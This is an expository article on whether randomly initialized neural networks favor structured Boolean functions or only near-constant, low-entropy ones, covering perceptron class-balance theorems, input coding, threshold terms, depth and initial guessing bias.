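# Do neural network priors favor structured functions, or only functions that are nearly constant?

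## Random networks, Boolean functions and the objection

A neural network computes its output from adjustable numbers, chiefly the weights on the connections between its artificial neurons. Engineers usually set these numbers at random, then train the network by changing them until it fits a set of examples. Even before training, the network computes some function, and random weights produce certain functions far more often than others. The probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes a function f is written P(f), and this distribution is called the network's prior over functions.

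The prior matters because it may explain generalization, which is a trained network's success on inputs outside its training examples. Large networks can fit nearly any set of labels, even random ones, so the examples don't determine what a network will do on other inputs. Most functions that fit the examples would do badly on those inputs, but trained networks usually do well. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, proposed that the prior explains this because random weights overwhelmingly produce simple functions, real tasks mostly call for simple functions, and training finds functions roughly in proportion to their prior probability. More recently, Fink (2026), in *Why AI works*, derives an exponential bias toward simple functions from the repeated application of logical rules in a fully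 connected architecture.

The simple functions that random networks produce most often are constant or nearly constant, meaning they give the same output for every input or for all but a few. Critics argue that a preference for such functions may have little to do with structure.

### Truth tables and two ways to measure them

Most of the evidence comes from Boolean functions, which take n bits and return a single bit. A truth table lists the function's output for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. For n = 7 the table has 128 rows, so the output column is a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the training examples fix half of the rows, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions still agree with every example, so the puzzle about generalization arises even at this small scale.

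The small scale also makes P(f) measurable. A researcher draws a set of weights, feeds the network all 128 inputs, records the string of outputs, and repeats this many times. The share of draws that yield a given string is an estimate of that function's probability.

The class balance of a function, t, is the number of inputs to which it gives the output 1. Its entropy depends on t alone. With p = t/2ⁿ,

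H(f) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A constant function has entropy 0, and one that outputs 0 and 1 equally often has entropy 1. A seven-input function that outputs 1 on a single row has an entropy of about 0.07. Entropy depends only on how many inputs get each output, so shuffling the output column leaves it unchanged.

Simplicity here means having a short description. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the output string, but no algorithm can compute it. Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used Lempel-Ziv complexity as a stand-in. The procedure reads the string from one end and cuts off a "word" each time it finds a new pattern. For a string of N bits, the complexity is log₂ N times the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading; constant strings get the value log₂ N by definition. The result depends somewhat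 on the order in which the inputs are listed. Valle Pérez and colleagues used numerical order and judged the effect negligible for simple orderings.

Another measure is formula length, which Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) define in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* as the number of binary connectives, such as "and" and "or", in the shortest Boolean formula for the function.

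Four functions of seven bits show how far entropy and simplicity can come apart. The Lempel-Ziv values follow from the formula above.

| Function | t | Entropy | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 7 | always output 0 |
| Single-input function | 64 | 1 | 21 | copy the last bit |
| Parity | 64 | 1 | 91 | output 1 if an odd number of bits are 1 |
| Random evenly split table | 64 | 1 | roughly 140 | list the rows |

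Entropy distinguishes the constant function from the other three, but is the same for those three. Copying the last bit gives the string 010101..., which is about as regular as a non-constant string can be.

Parity is a more awkward case because measures of simplicity differ most on it. It takes one sentence to describe, but the second half of its output string is the first half with every bit flipped, and Lempel-Ziv complexity counts repetition as simple, but not flipping. Formula length is just as sensitive to the choice of language. Six "exclusive or" connectives are enough for parity on seven bits, but it needs 64 terms of seven variables each when written as an "or" of "and" terms, the form Valle Pérez and colleagues used for their own formula measure. Any claim of a bias toward simplicity therefore depends on the measure.

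Low entropy implies fairly low complexity, but the converse does not hold. A truth table with few 1s has a fairly short description, because one can list the exceptions. Mingard and colleagues used this to show that a function with n inputs and t 1s in its table has a formula with fewer than 2n × min(t, 2ⁿ − t) connectives. For seven inputs and a single 1, the limit is 14. For an evenly split function of seven inputs it is 896, which rules out very little.

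### The 2018 experiment

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and one output. The hidden neurons were ReLUs, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise. They checked that this network can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions, so the functions it cannot express could not by themselves explain a lopsided result.

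They drew 10¹⁰ sets of weights for the main ranking of functions by frequency. They also drew 10⁷ sets from each of several other Gaussian and uniform distributions with different variances, and the ranking curve hardly changed. Some functions appeared many times, and the frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as a sample of that size could show. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice in 10¹⁰ draws would be below one in 10¹⁸.

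The paper's estimate for the full range of P(f) is 39 orders of magnitude. That number is an extrapolation. The measured curve closely follows a Zipf law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸).

The fit is impressive because the law has no adjustable parameters here. It predicts a probability of about 1% for the most common function and about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹ for the rarest. But 10¹⁰ draws cannot measure probabilities below about 10⁻¹⁰, so roughly thirty of the 39 orders of magnitude depend on assuming that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the measured range. The weaker claim that P(f) is extremely uneven does not depend on this assumption.

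To see which functions were the common ones, the team plotted probability against Lempel-Ziv complexity for a sample of 10⁸ draws. They left out functions that appeared only once, since a single appearance can badly overstate a tiny probability. Every high-probability function had low complexity, and the highest probability at each level of complexity fell as complexity rose. Over the plot they drew an upper bound,

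P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K(f) + b),

where K(f) is the approximate complexity and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. Each further unit of complexity thus lowers the ceiling by the same factor.

The bound comes from earlier work by Dingle, Camargo and Louis on input-output maps, such as the map from an RNA sequence to its folded structure. It rests on the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory, which relates the probability of an output to the length of its shortest description. The main conditions are that the map is simple to describe and that many inputs lead to the same output. For a neural network, the inputs are the weights and the outputs are whole functions. Mingard and colleagues cite a rough estimate of the slope a, obtained by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions the network can produce by the largest complexity among them.

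The 2018 team found similar patterns with other measures, including formula size and the share of inputs whose output changes when one bit flips. They also studied a four-layer convolutional network labeling 1,000 images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, and estimated the probabilities of 250 randomly produced labelings. More probable labelings had fewer images close to the boundary between the two classes.

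### The objection

A constant function is as simple as possible by every one of these measures, and constants are also the functions that random networks produce most often. Filling in a truth table at random takes 128 separate coin flips, whereas each weight in a network affects many inputs at once. Raising the weight on one bit raises the weighted sum for all 64 inputs in which that bit is 1, so the outputs move together and tend to be the same.

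A perceptron is a network with no hidden layer. Suppose it has seven weights and no threshold term, the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum. If all seven weights are negative, it outputs 0 on every input. When weights are drawn symmetrically around zero, this has a probability of 1 in 128. If every truth table were equally likely, the same function would have a probability of 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. Sharing weights across inputs therefore makes this constant function more than 10³⁶ times as likely. This explanation does not rely on patterns, regularities or short programs, and other models that score their inputs with shared coefficients should show much the same effect.

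If so, the downward slope in the 2018 plot is weak evidence for a preference for structure. Nearly constant functions have low complexity and high probability. Most evenly split functions are complex, and for seven inputs there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ of them, compared with two constants and 256 functions that differ from a constant on one row. Any prior that gives nearly constant functions a substantial share of the total probability will tend to produce a falling curve, even if it depends only on t. Other complexity measures have the same problem because they all give nearly constant functions low scores. These functions have short formulas, and few of their inputs have a neighbor with a different output. The image result can be explained the same way, because a labeling that puts almost every image in one class has few images near a boundary.

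The objection also matters for generalization. A classifier that distinguishes two equally common kinds of image must give each label about half the time. A prior that favors only constant functions makes such a classifier less likely.

### Who has made it

This objection is mostly informal and appears in comment threads under blog posts about the work. Critics there have pointed out that outputs clump when they share weights, and concluded that nothing about the result is special to neural networks. One of the researchers who proved that the perceptron is biased toward low entropy conceded in such a thread that this is a fairly trivial bias toward simplicity. He added that it does not explain why a string like 010101... is more common than other strings with equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

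The proponents raise parts of the same worry in their own papers. Valle Pérez and colleagues call entropy a weak measure of complexity. They also used evenly split target functions to check whether the link between complexity and generalization was only a by-product of entropy, but the check measured errors after training, not P(f) itself. Mingard and colleagues named low entropy in their title and treated differences among functions with the same t as a separate matter.

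The objection does not appear in two published sets of peer reviews, where one might expect it. The first set concerns *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, a later paper by Mingard, Louis and colleagues in *Nature Communications*. One referee criticized the Boolean setting at length, calling a seven-input network extremely unrealistic. The researchers replied that physicists had learned a great deal about magnetism from the Ising model, a drastically simplified picture of a magnet, and they added a test with 128 Boolean inputs. Another referee asked whether existing theory of very wide networks had already settled the question, but no referee asked how much of the bias was a preference for constant functions.

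The second set of reviews, from NeurIPS, concerns *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2019). The paper proves that changing a random network's classification of an n-bit input typically requires flipping at least on the order of √(n/log n) bits. Reviewers questioned the Gaussian approximation, the novelty and the placement of the experiments. None pointed out that most inputs to a nearly constant function are also far from any input with a different label.

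### A different complaint about the bound

The same threads contain another criticism, easily confused with this one, about the logic of the coding-theorem bound. The bound is an upper limit, so it prevents complex functions from having high probability but does not guarantee that simple functions have high probability. A model with almost no abilities can therefore satisfy it. For example, if a model can compute only the two constant functions, each half the time, the bound holds because both functions are simple and every other function has probability zero.

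The proponents accept much of this. Valle Pérez and colleagues write that the argument shows what form a map's bias will take if it has one, but does not prove that it has any. Mingard and colleagues list the same point among the bound's limitations. *A brief note on simplicity bias*, a forum post, separates a bound on individual functions from the stronger claim that choosing at random among the weights that fit the data favors simpler functions. It treats the stronger claim as better evidence of a real bias.

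The 2018 measurements partly answer this complaint, because they come from a network that can compute nearly every function and still produces simple ones very often. They do much less to answer the near-constant objection, because people who raise it accept that the bias is real and question what kind of simplicity it favors.

### Splitting the prior in two

Every function has exactly one class balance, so its probability factors exactly:

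P(f) = P(t) × P(f given t).

The first factor, P(t), is the probability that random weights produce a function with t ones in its output column. The second is the share of that probability that goes to f. The equation is exact and holds for any network.

Critics and proponents agree on the first factor: random networks favor low-entropy functions, meaning those with extreme values of t. Mingard and colleagues proved that for the perceptron without a threshold term, every value of t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 is equally likely. Since so few functions have extreme values of t, each of those functions gets a large share of the probability.

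The strict form of the objection is that the second factor is flat. A hypothetical prior of this kind, the entropy-only prior, gives all functions with the same t the same probability. Copying the last bit, computing parity and reproducing one particular random, evenly split table would then each have a probability of at most one in 2.4 × 10³⁷. A preference for structure would make copying the last bit far more likely than the random table, although the two functions have the same entropy.

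The dispute is about the second factor, specifically whether random weights still favor functions with short descriptions among those that output 1 equally often. A perceptron with seven inputs can compute at most 2⁴⁹ of the 2¹²⁸ functions, even with a threshold term, and the second factor is zero for all the rest. For a network this limited, the question is whether the probabilities also differ among the functions it can compute.

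## Why a random perceptron makes every class balance equally likely

The theorem of Mingard and colleagues about the perceptron without a threshold term rests on two further conditions: each of the n inputs is coded as 0 or 1, and the distribution of weights treats positive and negative values alike. Then

P(t) = 2⁻ⁿ for every t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

A random perceptron with seven inputs is therefore equally likely to output 1 on 0, 64 or 127 of its 128 inputs. It cannot output 1 on all 128, because the input 0000000 always gives a weighted sum of zero and the perceptron outputs 1 only when the sum is above zero.

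The theorem requires that flipping the sign of any one weight leave the weight distribution unchanged. This holds for Gaussian weights with mean zero and for uniform weights on a range centered at zero. The weights can have different spreads, and their sizes can depend on one another. The theorem may fail when weights can cancel exactly. For example, if every weight is +1 or −1, a two-input perceptron outputs 1 for exactly one of the four input combinations half the time and never for exactly two. With continuous distributions, exact cancellation has probability zero.

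### The proof

We can draw the weights' absolute values first and then their signs. By symmetry, all 2ⁿ sign patterns are equally likely whatever the absolute values are. There are also 2ⁿ possible values of t. If each sign pattern gives a different t, then each value of t comes from exactly one pattern and has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

To show this, fix the sizes of the weights. Let S be the set of bits whose weights are positive, and let a(S) be the total size of those weights. An input can also be treated as the set X of its bits that are 1. Its weighted sum is the total size of the positive weights in X minus the total size of the negative ones.

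Now build another set, Y, from X by reversing the membership of every bit in S. Bits of S that were in X leave, bits of S that were not in X enter, and all other bits stay as they were. Working out the total size of Y gives

weighted sum for X = a(S) − a(Y).

The perceptron therefore outputs 1 on X exactly when a(Y) is smaller than a(S). As X runs through all 2ⁿ inputs, Y runs through all 2ⁿ sets of bits, each once. So t is the number of sets with a smaller total size than S, which is the position of S when all the sets are listed from smallest total to largest, counting from 0. Without ties, different sets have different positions, which completes the proof.

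The ranking is easy to see with weights of size 1, 2 and 4, because the eight possible totals are the whole numbers from 0 to 7. If the signs are +, − and +, the perceptron computes x₁ − 2x₂ + 4x₃. The positive weights add up to 5, and the result is above zero on exactly five of the eight inputs.

Statisticians have used the same symmetry to build confidence intervals. Each input to the perceptron selects a subset of the weights and adds them up, much as a statistician might compute a value from part of a sample. The 2ⁿ − 1 sums from nonempty subsets divide the number line into 2ⁿ intervals, and the theorem means that zero is equally likely to fall in any of them. Values with this property are called typical values for zero. *Sets of Typical Subsamples* (Atkins and Sherman, 1990) gives a condition under which a collection of subsamples provides typical values when the data come from a continuous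 distribution symmetric about zero.

### Two inputs in full

With two inputs, the weights have only four possible sign patterns. The sign pattern and which weight is larger in absolute value together determine the function. The table assumes that the two weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the larger.

| Signs of w₁, w₂ | Larger in size | Outputs on 00, 01, 10, 11 | t | Function | Probability |
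|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −, − | either | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | always 0 | 1/4 |
| +, − | w₂ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | first bit and not second | 1/8 |
| −, + | w₁ | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | second bit and not first | 1/8 |
| +, − | w₁ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | copy the first bit | 1/8 |
| −, + | w₂ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | copy the second bit | 1/8 |
| +, + | either | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | first bit or second | 1/4 |

Each value of t has a total probability of 1/4. The other ten Boolean functions of two bits, including parity and the constant 1, have probability zero.

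The class balances stay equally likely even if the second weight is always larger in magnitude. The signs (+, −) then always give t = 1 and the signs (−, +) always give t = 2, so P(t) is unchanged. However, the probability is split differently among functions with the same t. At t = 2, for example, the function that copies the second bit now has all of the probability.

The probabilities can also be found geometrically. On a plane with w₁ and w₂ as axes, the function changes only when the weights cross one of the lines w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 0. These lines cut the plane into six wedges, one for each function. For Gaussian weights of equal variance, a function's probability is its wedge's share of the circle. Two wedges span 90 degrees and the other four span 45.

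### From equal class balances to unequal functions

The prior over functions is biased even though P(t) is flat, as you can see by dividing the probability at each t among the functions that have that t.

The ranking in the proof gives the number of functions when t is small. For t = 0, every weight is negative, so there is one function. For t = 1, only the smallest weight is positive, and any of the n weights could be the smallest, so there are n functions. For t = 2, only the second-smallest weight is positive, and the function also depends on which weight is smallest, so there are n(n − 1) functions. For t = 3, the outcome depends on whether the third-smallest weight is larger or smaller than the two below it combined. The counts for seven inputs are as follows.

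| t | Functions the perceptron can compute | Average probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/128 |
| 1 | 7 | 1/896 |
| 2 | 42 | 1/5,376 |
| 3 | 126 | 1/16,128 |

Flipping the sign of every weight reverses the output on every input except all zeros. There are therefore as many functions at 127 − t as at t, with one at t = 127 and seven at t = 126.

Counting the functions for middle values of t is harder. With n input bits, the boundaries between functions in the space of weights are 2ⁿ − 1 planes (or their higher-dimensional equivalents), one for each nonzero input. Mathematicians call these planes the resonance arrangement, and each region between them corresponds to one function. Three input bits give 32 regions, according to *The Universality of the Resonance Arrangement and its Betti Numbers* (2020). The ranking argument divides the 32 functions into groups of 1, 3, 6, 6, 6, 6,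 3 and 1 as t goes from 0 to 7.

The total for seven inputs follows approximately from a formula of Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*. It concerns the smallest number of labeled examples needed to single out one perceptron function, threshold terms allowed, from all the others. If A is the average of this number over all such functions, H is how many of them there are, and R is the number of regions in the resonance arrangement, then

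A = 2ⁿ⁺¹ R / H.

Anthony also shows that A lies between n + 1 and 2n. For seven inputs, H is about 8.4 billion, so R must be roughly between 260 million and 460 million. Mingard and colleagues had earlier extrapolated a figure of 397 million from the probabilities they measured.

These functions are divided among 128 values of t, so each value has at least two million functions on average. Some class balance must therefore contain at least two million functions, whose average probability is below four in a billion. The constant function is about two million times as likely as a typical member of that group. This difference is the entropy bias, and the theorem proves that it exists, which the coding-theorem argument could not do.

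The bias holds on average, but entropy does not exactly determine a function's probability. The function that outputs 1 whenever any bit is 1 has t = 127 and a probability of 1/128, the same as the constant function. It has the same entropy as the functions with t = 1, which are only a seventh as likely. The perceptron can compute only seven of the 128 seven-bit functions with a single 1 in their truth table, those where the 1 falls on an input with exactly one bit on.

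### What a typical draw looks like

A random perceptron can be biased toward individual low-entropy functions without usually computing a nearly constant one. *A brief note on simplicity bias* makes the general point that even when each simple function is more likely than each complex one, most draws can still be complex because there are so many more complex functions.

In this case the figures can be calculated exactly. About half of all random seven-input perceptrons give each output for at least a quarter of the inputs. About one in ten gives the rarer output for six or fewer of the 128 possible inputs. The average entropy is about 0.72.

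Still, these draws are far more lopsided than functions picked uniformly at random from all 2¹²⁸, whose t has a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of about 5.7. Roughly 96% of those functions have a t between 53 and 75, while the random perceptron's t falls in that range only 18% of the time. Two inputs picked at random get the same output about two thirds of the time with the perceptron, compared with half the time with a uniformly picked function.

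### Inputs coded as −1 and +1

This result depends on coding the inputs as 0 and 1. If the bits are coded as −1 and +1 instead, still with no threshold term, flipping every bit of an input reverses the sign of its weighted sum. Exactly one input in each pair of opposite inputs gets the output 1, so t equals 2ⁿ⁻¹ on every draw. For seven inputs, t is always 64 and every function has an entropy of 1, so the entropy bias disappears.

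With two inputs, the sign of every output now depends only on the weight with the larger absolute value and its input. The perceptron can therefore only copy or flip one of the two bits, which gives four possible functions, each with probability 1/4.

Shared weights produce nearly constant functions only if they push the sums for many inputs in the same direction. The simplest version of the critics' explanation, that outputs clump because each weight affects many inputs, leaves out this condition. In the −1/+1 perceptron, every weight affects every input, yet the perceptron never computes a constant. Raising a weight raises the sum for half of the inputs and lowers it for the other half. With 0/1 coding, shared weights do push many sums in the same direction, because a positive weight either raises an input's sum or leaves it unchanged.

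A substitution that Anthony uses to simplify a proof makes the difference between the codings explicit. Write each 0/1 bit as x = (s + 1)/2, where s is −1 or +1. Then

w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ = ½(w₁s₁ + ... + wₙsₙ) + ½(w₁ + ... + wₙ).

The last part is the same for every input, so it acts as a threshold term. A 0/1 perceptron without a threshold term is therefore equivalent to a −1/+1 perceptron whose threshold term is half the sum of the original weights. If the weights are independent with mean zero, this term has the same variance as the part that depends on the input. It is often large enough to determine the output for most inputs.

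### How special the exception is

Some networks with hidden layers also compute only evenly split functions. An appendix to the paper by Mingard and colleagues shows that networks of tanh neurons, whose response curve is symmetric about zero, give opposite outputs to opposite inputs when the coding is −1/+1 and there are no threshold terms. Mingard and colleagues therefore describe the −1/+1 perceptron too narrowly when they call it a singular result of the perceptron's symmetries and the only exception they found to a general bias toward low entropy.

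The effect extends beyond truth tables. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) studied how untrained networks divide a dataset between two classes. Their theory assumes random Gaussian inputs, very wide hidden layers and threshold terms set to zero. If the data are centered on zero and the neurons are linear, or have other responses symmetric about zero, the share of inputs assigned to each class approaches one half as the dataset grows. Scaling the inputs to lie between 0 and 1 makes the split uneven. In a ReLU network, shifting all the data far enough from zero puts every input in one class.

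They also used this dependence to vary the imbalance while keeping the architecture fixed. They changed only how they standardized photographs of cats and dogs, which altered how lopsided the untrained network's predictions were. The more lopsided networks took longer to lose the imbalance during training, and their accuracy improved more slowly.

Mingard and colleagues' claim that the exception is fragile is better supported. Adding ReLU layers or a large enough threshold term to the −1/+1 perceptron restores the preference for low entropy.

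Other input codings change more than P(t). In an extreme case, each row of the truth table has its own weight, so no two inputs share one. A random perceptron with this coding makes all truth tables equally likely. Mingard, Pointing and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the equivalence between quantum neural networks and perceptrons*, tested several codings, including one with this property. They showed that a quantum neural network, a quantum circuit with adjustable settings, is mathematically equivalent to a perceptron acting on products of pairs of input values. They then trained such perceptrons on half of the truth table for each of 100 functions of seven bits and measured the errors on the other half.

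The coding that kept all inputs separate gave 50% error on every function. Two other codings did well on nearly constant functions but poorly on regular, evenly split ones. The exception was parity, which one of the two was designed to learn. A coding close to the original bits did better on regular functions, including some with a fairly even split. These are errors after training, so they are only indirect evidence about P(f). They suggest that the choice of coding can determine whether a model has no bias, a bias toward low entropy alone, or a bias toward structure as well.

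Recoding 0 as −1 does not change the task or its truth tables. The perceptron's preference for low entropy must therefore come from where the inputs lie relative to zero, not from regularities in the functions. The critics are right that a flat distribution over class balance, P(t), is no evidence of a preference for structure. But the −1/+1 perceptron also provides a test of the rest of their claim, because all of its probability is at a single value of t. Any differences in probability among its functions must be fixed-balance bias.

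## How threshold terms and depth push networks toward constant functions

Unlike the −1/+1 perceptron, most networks have threshold terms and hidden layers. With ReLU neurons, both generally move probability toward the two constant functions.

### Adding a random threshold term

A perceptron with a threshold term b outputs 1 when its weighted sum plus b is above zero. Because b is the same for every input, its sign determines all the outputs when b is much larger in magnitude than the weighted sums. If b is drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero, it is negative half the time. So as the spread of b grows, the probability that every output is 0, P(t = 0), approaches 1/2, as does the probability that every output is 1, P(t = 2ⁿ).

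A tiny threshold term b has the opposite effect, lowering P(t = 0). It can change the output only for the all-zeros input, whose weighted sum is exactly zero. That input gets the output 1 when b is positive, which happens half the time, so half of the perceptrons that would have computed the constant 0 no longer do. Mingard and colleagues show that P(t = 0) drops from 2⁻ⁿ to 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. The constant 1 becomes possible, also with probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, and every other value of t keeps a probability of 2⁻ⁿ.

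They also sampled seven-input perceptrons, drawing the weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the threshold term from a Gaussian whose standard deviation, σ_b, they varied. As σ_b grew, probability moved to both ends of the distribution of t, and P(t = 0) rose toward 1/2.

An input's weighted sum is at most the total of the positive weights, so the perceptron computes the constant 0 exactly when b is negative and its absolute value is at least that total. For seven Gaussian weights, this condition gives the size of the effect as follows.

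| σ_b | P(t = 0) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% (1/128) |
| barely above 0 | 0.4% (1/256) |
| 1 | about 5% |
| 10 | about 39% |
| very large | approaches 50% |

The constant functions 0 and 1 are equally probable for any σ_b above zero. When the threshold term varies as much as a single weight, about one perceptron in ten is constant, compared with one in 128 with no threshold term.

### The part of the sum that all inputs share

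The threshold term is one example of a more general cause of nearly constant functions. For any fixed weights, the sign of the network's final weighted sum determines its output. If the average of this sum over all inputs is far from zero compared with how much the sum varies between inputs, almost every input gets the same output.

Francazi and colleagues use "initial guessing bias" as the name for an untrained network's tendency to favor one class. They measure it with a ratio, γ: the variance of the average from one random network to another, divided by the variance from one input to another within a network. In very wide networks both quantities are Gaussian, so the fraction p of inputs that get the output 1 is

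p = Φ(√γ Z),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Z is a standard normal number drawn once for each network.

*When Bias Meets Trainability* (Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the shape of this distribution depends only on γ. When γ is below 1, p clusters around one half. When γ is exactly 1, all values of p are equally likely. When γ is above 1, the distribution has peaks at 0 and 1. In the 0/1 perceptron without a threshold term, the shared and varying parts of the weighted sum have equal variances, so γ = 1, which agrees with the perceptron's flat P(t).

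Bassi and colleagues also prove that γ determines how strongly a network's sums for two different inputs are correlated across random draws of the weights:

correlation = γ / (1 + γ).

The proof assumes infinitely wide layers and a large set of uncorrelated inputs of equal length. Under these conditions, the effect of depth on class balance depends only on how the correlation between two inputs changes from layer to layer.

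### What a ReLU layer does to two inputs

Suppose two inputs have weighted sums with correlation ρ at some layer, and write ρ as cos θ. If the network is infinitely wide and has no threshold terms, the correlation at the next layer is

ρ' = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

The simplest case is two uncorrelated inputs, for which ρ = 0. Each neuron receives two independent sums, one for each input. If these are standard normal, they average zero, but ReLU turns every negative value into 0, so the neuron's outputs average 1/√(2π), about 0.4. The product of the two outputs averages 1/(2π), and the square of either one averages 1/2. Dividing the first average by the second gives a correlation of 1/π, about 0.32. The correlation is positive after one layer because ReLU gives both inputs' representations a positive average.

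The next set of random weights mixes these values without changing their correlation on average, and the next ReLU raises it again. Luther and Seung (2019) explain in *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* that multiplying by random weights preserves the ratio of the shared part to the varying part, while ReLU raises the average and lowers the variance. Depth alone doesn't change the class balance. Mingard and colleagues prove that a network of linear neurons without threshold terms has the same P(t) as a perceptron, however many layers it has.

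The last step is from correlation to output labels. Two Gaussian sums with correlation cos θ have the same sign with probability 1 − θ/π, so this is how often the two inputs get the same output. If a network gives the output 1 to a fraction p of all inputs, two inputs picked at random get different outputs with probability

2p(1 − p).

The probability that a function gives two random inputs different labels is 1/2 if it splits the inputs evenly and 0 if it is constant. Averaged over random networks, this probability equals θ/π, where θ is the angle between the final hidden-layer representations of a typical pair of inputs. So when depth makes inputs get the same label more often, it also makes class balances more uneven.

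The next table shows the results of these formulas for inputs that start out uncorrelated. The last column gives the share of random networks whose rarer output occurs on fewer than 5% of inputs.

| Hidden layers | Correlation | Chance of same output | γ | Rarer output below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 60% | 0.47 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 66% | 0.98 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 71% | 1.5 | 18% |
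| 5 | 0.74 | 76% | 2.8 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 84% | 6.8 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 95% | 82 | 86% |

Two hidden layers bring uncorrelated inputs almost exactly to γ = 1, where the distribution of class balance is flat. Inputs made of 0/1 bits start at γ = 1, because two random inputs have a correlation of about 1/2. The first hidden layer raises this correlation to about 0.61, which makes extreme class balances more likely than even ones.

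Correlation rises toward 1 with every layer, so an infinitely deep network of this kind computes only constants. The approach is slower than exponential because, as Luther and Seung show, the recursion has a slope of exactly 1 at its endpoint. At large depths, the chance that two inputs get different outputs falls roughly as 3 divided by the number of layers. Networks with a few hidden layers are therefore far from constant. With three, two random inputs still get different outputs 29% of the time. Pairs that start closer together agree more often than random pairs at every depth, and this affects which functions are favored among those with the same class balance.

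Threshold terms can speed up the process. Suppose each layer's weights are small enough to shrink the signal. The contribution of the original input then fades with depth, while each layer adds new threshold terms that are the same for every input. Bassi and colleagues tested ReLU networks 10,000 neurons wide and 100 layers deep, with a threshold variance of 0.1. The correlation went to 1 for every weight variance they tried. When the weight variance was below 2, it approached 1 exponentially fast. (They divide the weight variance by the width of the layer, and at 2 the weights exactly make up for the signal that ReLU removes.)

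### A theorem about average entropy

Mingard and colleagues express this mechanism in terms of entropy in their Theorem 5.5. Adding a hidden layer to an infinitely wide ReLU network with Gaussian weights and no threshold terms does not raise its average entropy on any finite set of inputs. It lowers this average if at least one pair of inputs has a correlation below 1.

With threshold terms, the conclusion also holds if σ_b is large enough (σ_b > 1 is sufficient). For smaller values, the theorem guarantees a fall in entropy only once the network has enough layers.

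The proof starts from the rise in correlation. Higher correlations make it more likely that any given group of inputs all get the output 1, which raises the averages of t², t³ and all higher powers, where t is the number of inputs with output 1. The average of t stays at half the number of inputs because the two labels are equally likely. The higher powers enter the formula for average entropy with a minus sign, so entropy falls. Lemma H.8 in the appendix drops that minus sign and so has entropy rising, but the theorem gives the correct direction.

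The condition on σ_b matters only for inputs of different lengths. If two inputs have the same length, their correlation with threshold terms is a weighted average of 1 and the value without them, so it always rises. But threshold terms affect a short input more than a long one, which can lower the correlation between the two. Inputs coded as −1 and +1 all have the same length, so for them average entropy falls with each added layer, whatever the size of σ_b.

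The theorem compares entropy at different depths but doesn't give its absolute level. An evenly split −1/+1 perceptron and a lopsided 0/1 perceptron both move toward constant functions as they gain layers, but they start at different levels of entropy.

### Measurements in finite networks

The correlation formula is only approximate for real networks, whose layers have finite width. Mingard and colleagues sampled seven-input ReLU networks with hidden layers of 64 neurons. With 0/1 inputs, P(t) rose at both ends as they added layers but stayed fairly flat in the middle, even with eight hidden layers. With −1/+1 inputs, the single spike at t = 64 spread out as they added layers, and the distribution soon looked much like the one for 0/1 inputs.

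To test how much width matters, Luther and Seung built 50-layer ReLU networks with between 30 and 3,000 neurons per layer, drew 30 sets of random weights at each width, and fed in 100 random inputs. The shared part grew relative to the varying part at every width, but more slowly in narrow networks. The infinite-width prediction was an upper bound that the wider networks approached. The table above therefore probably overstates the effect of depth in small networks.

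Mingard and colleagues also tested networks on images, using a four-layer convolutional ReLU network with a single yes-or-no output and no pooling. They drew 10⁵ sets of weights and, for each set, counted how many of 100 fixed images got the output 1. The images came from CIFAR10 or from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They tried networks with and without threshold terms, and CIFAR10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 or with the mean of each pixel subtracted. The networks again favored lopsided splits, and Mingard and colleagues suggested that this is a generic property of ReLU networks.

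That suggestion is reasonable for plain ReLU networks but too broad for the networks people commonly use, which often have other components between the ReLUs. Some of these components stop the shared part from building up.

### Activation functions and pooling

For networks with one very wide hidden layer, no threshold terms and Gaussian data centered on zero, Francazi and colleagues prove that there is no initial guessing bias if and only if each hidden neuron's output, after any pooling, averages zero over the data. Tanh outputs meet this condition, but ReLU outputs do not, because they are never negative. Subtracting a suitable constant from the ReLU output removes the bias and keeps the neuron nonlinear.

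Max pooling makes the imbalance worse. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest output in each group of neurons. This raises the average output further above zero, and larger groups raise it more. With one ReLU layer and no pooling, the distribution is broad, but an even split is the most likely outcome. Adding max pooling makes the extremes most likely, where nearly all inputs fall in one class.

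In an experiment on CIFAR10 photographs of cats and dogs, untrained two-layer convolutional networks with tanh neurons and average pooling most often labeled half of the photographs as dogs. With ReLU and max pooling, the most common outcomes were labeling all of the photographs as dogs or none of them.

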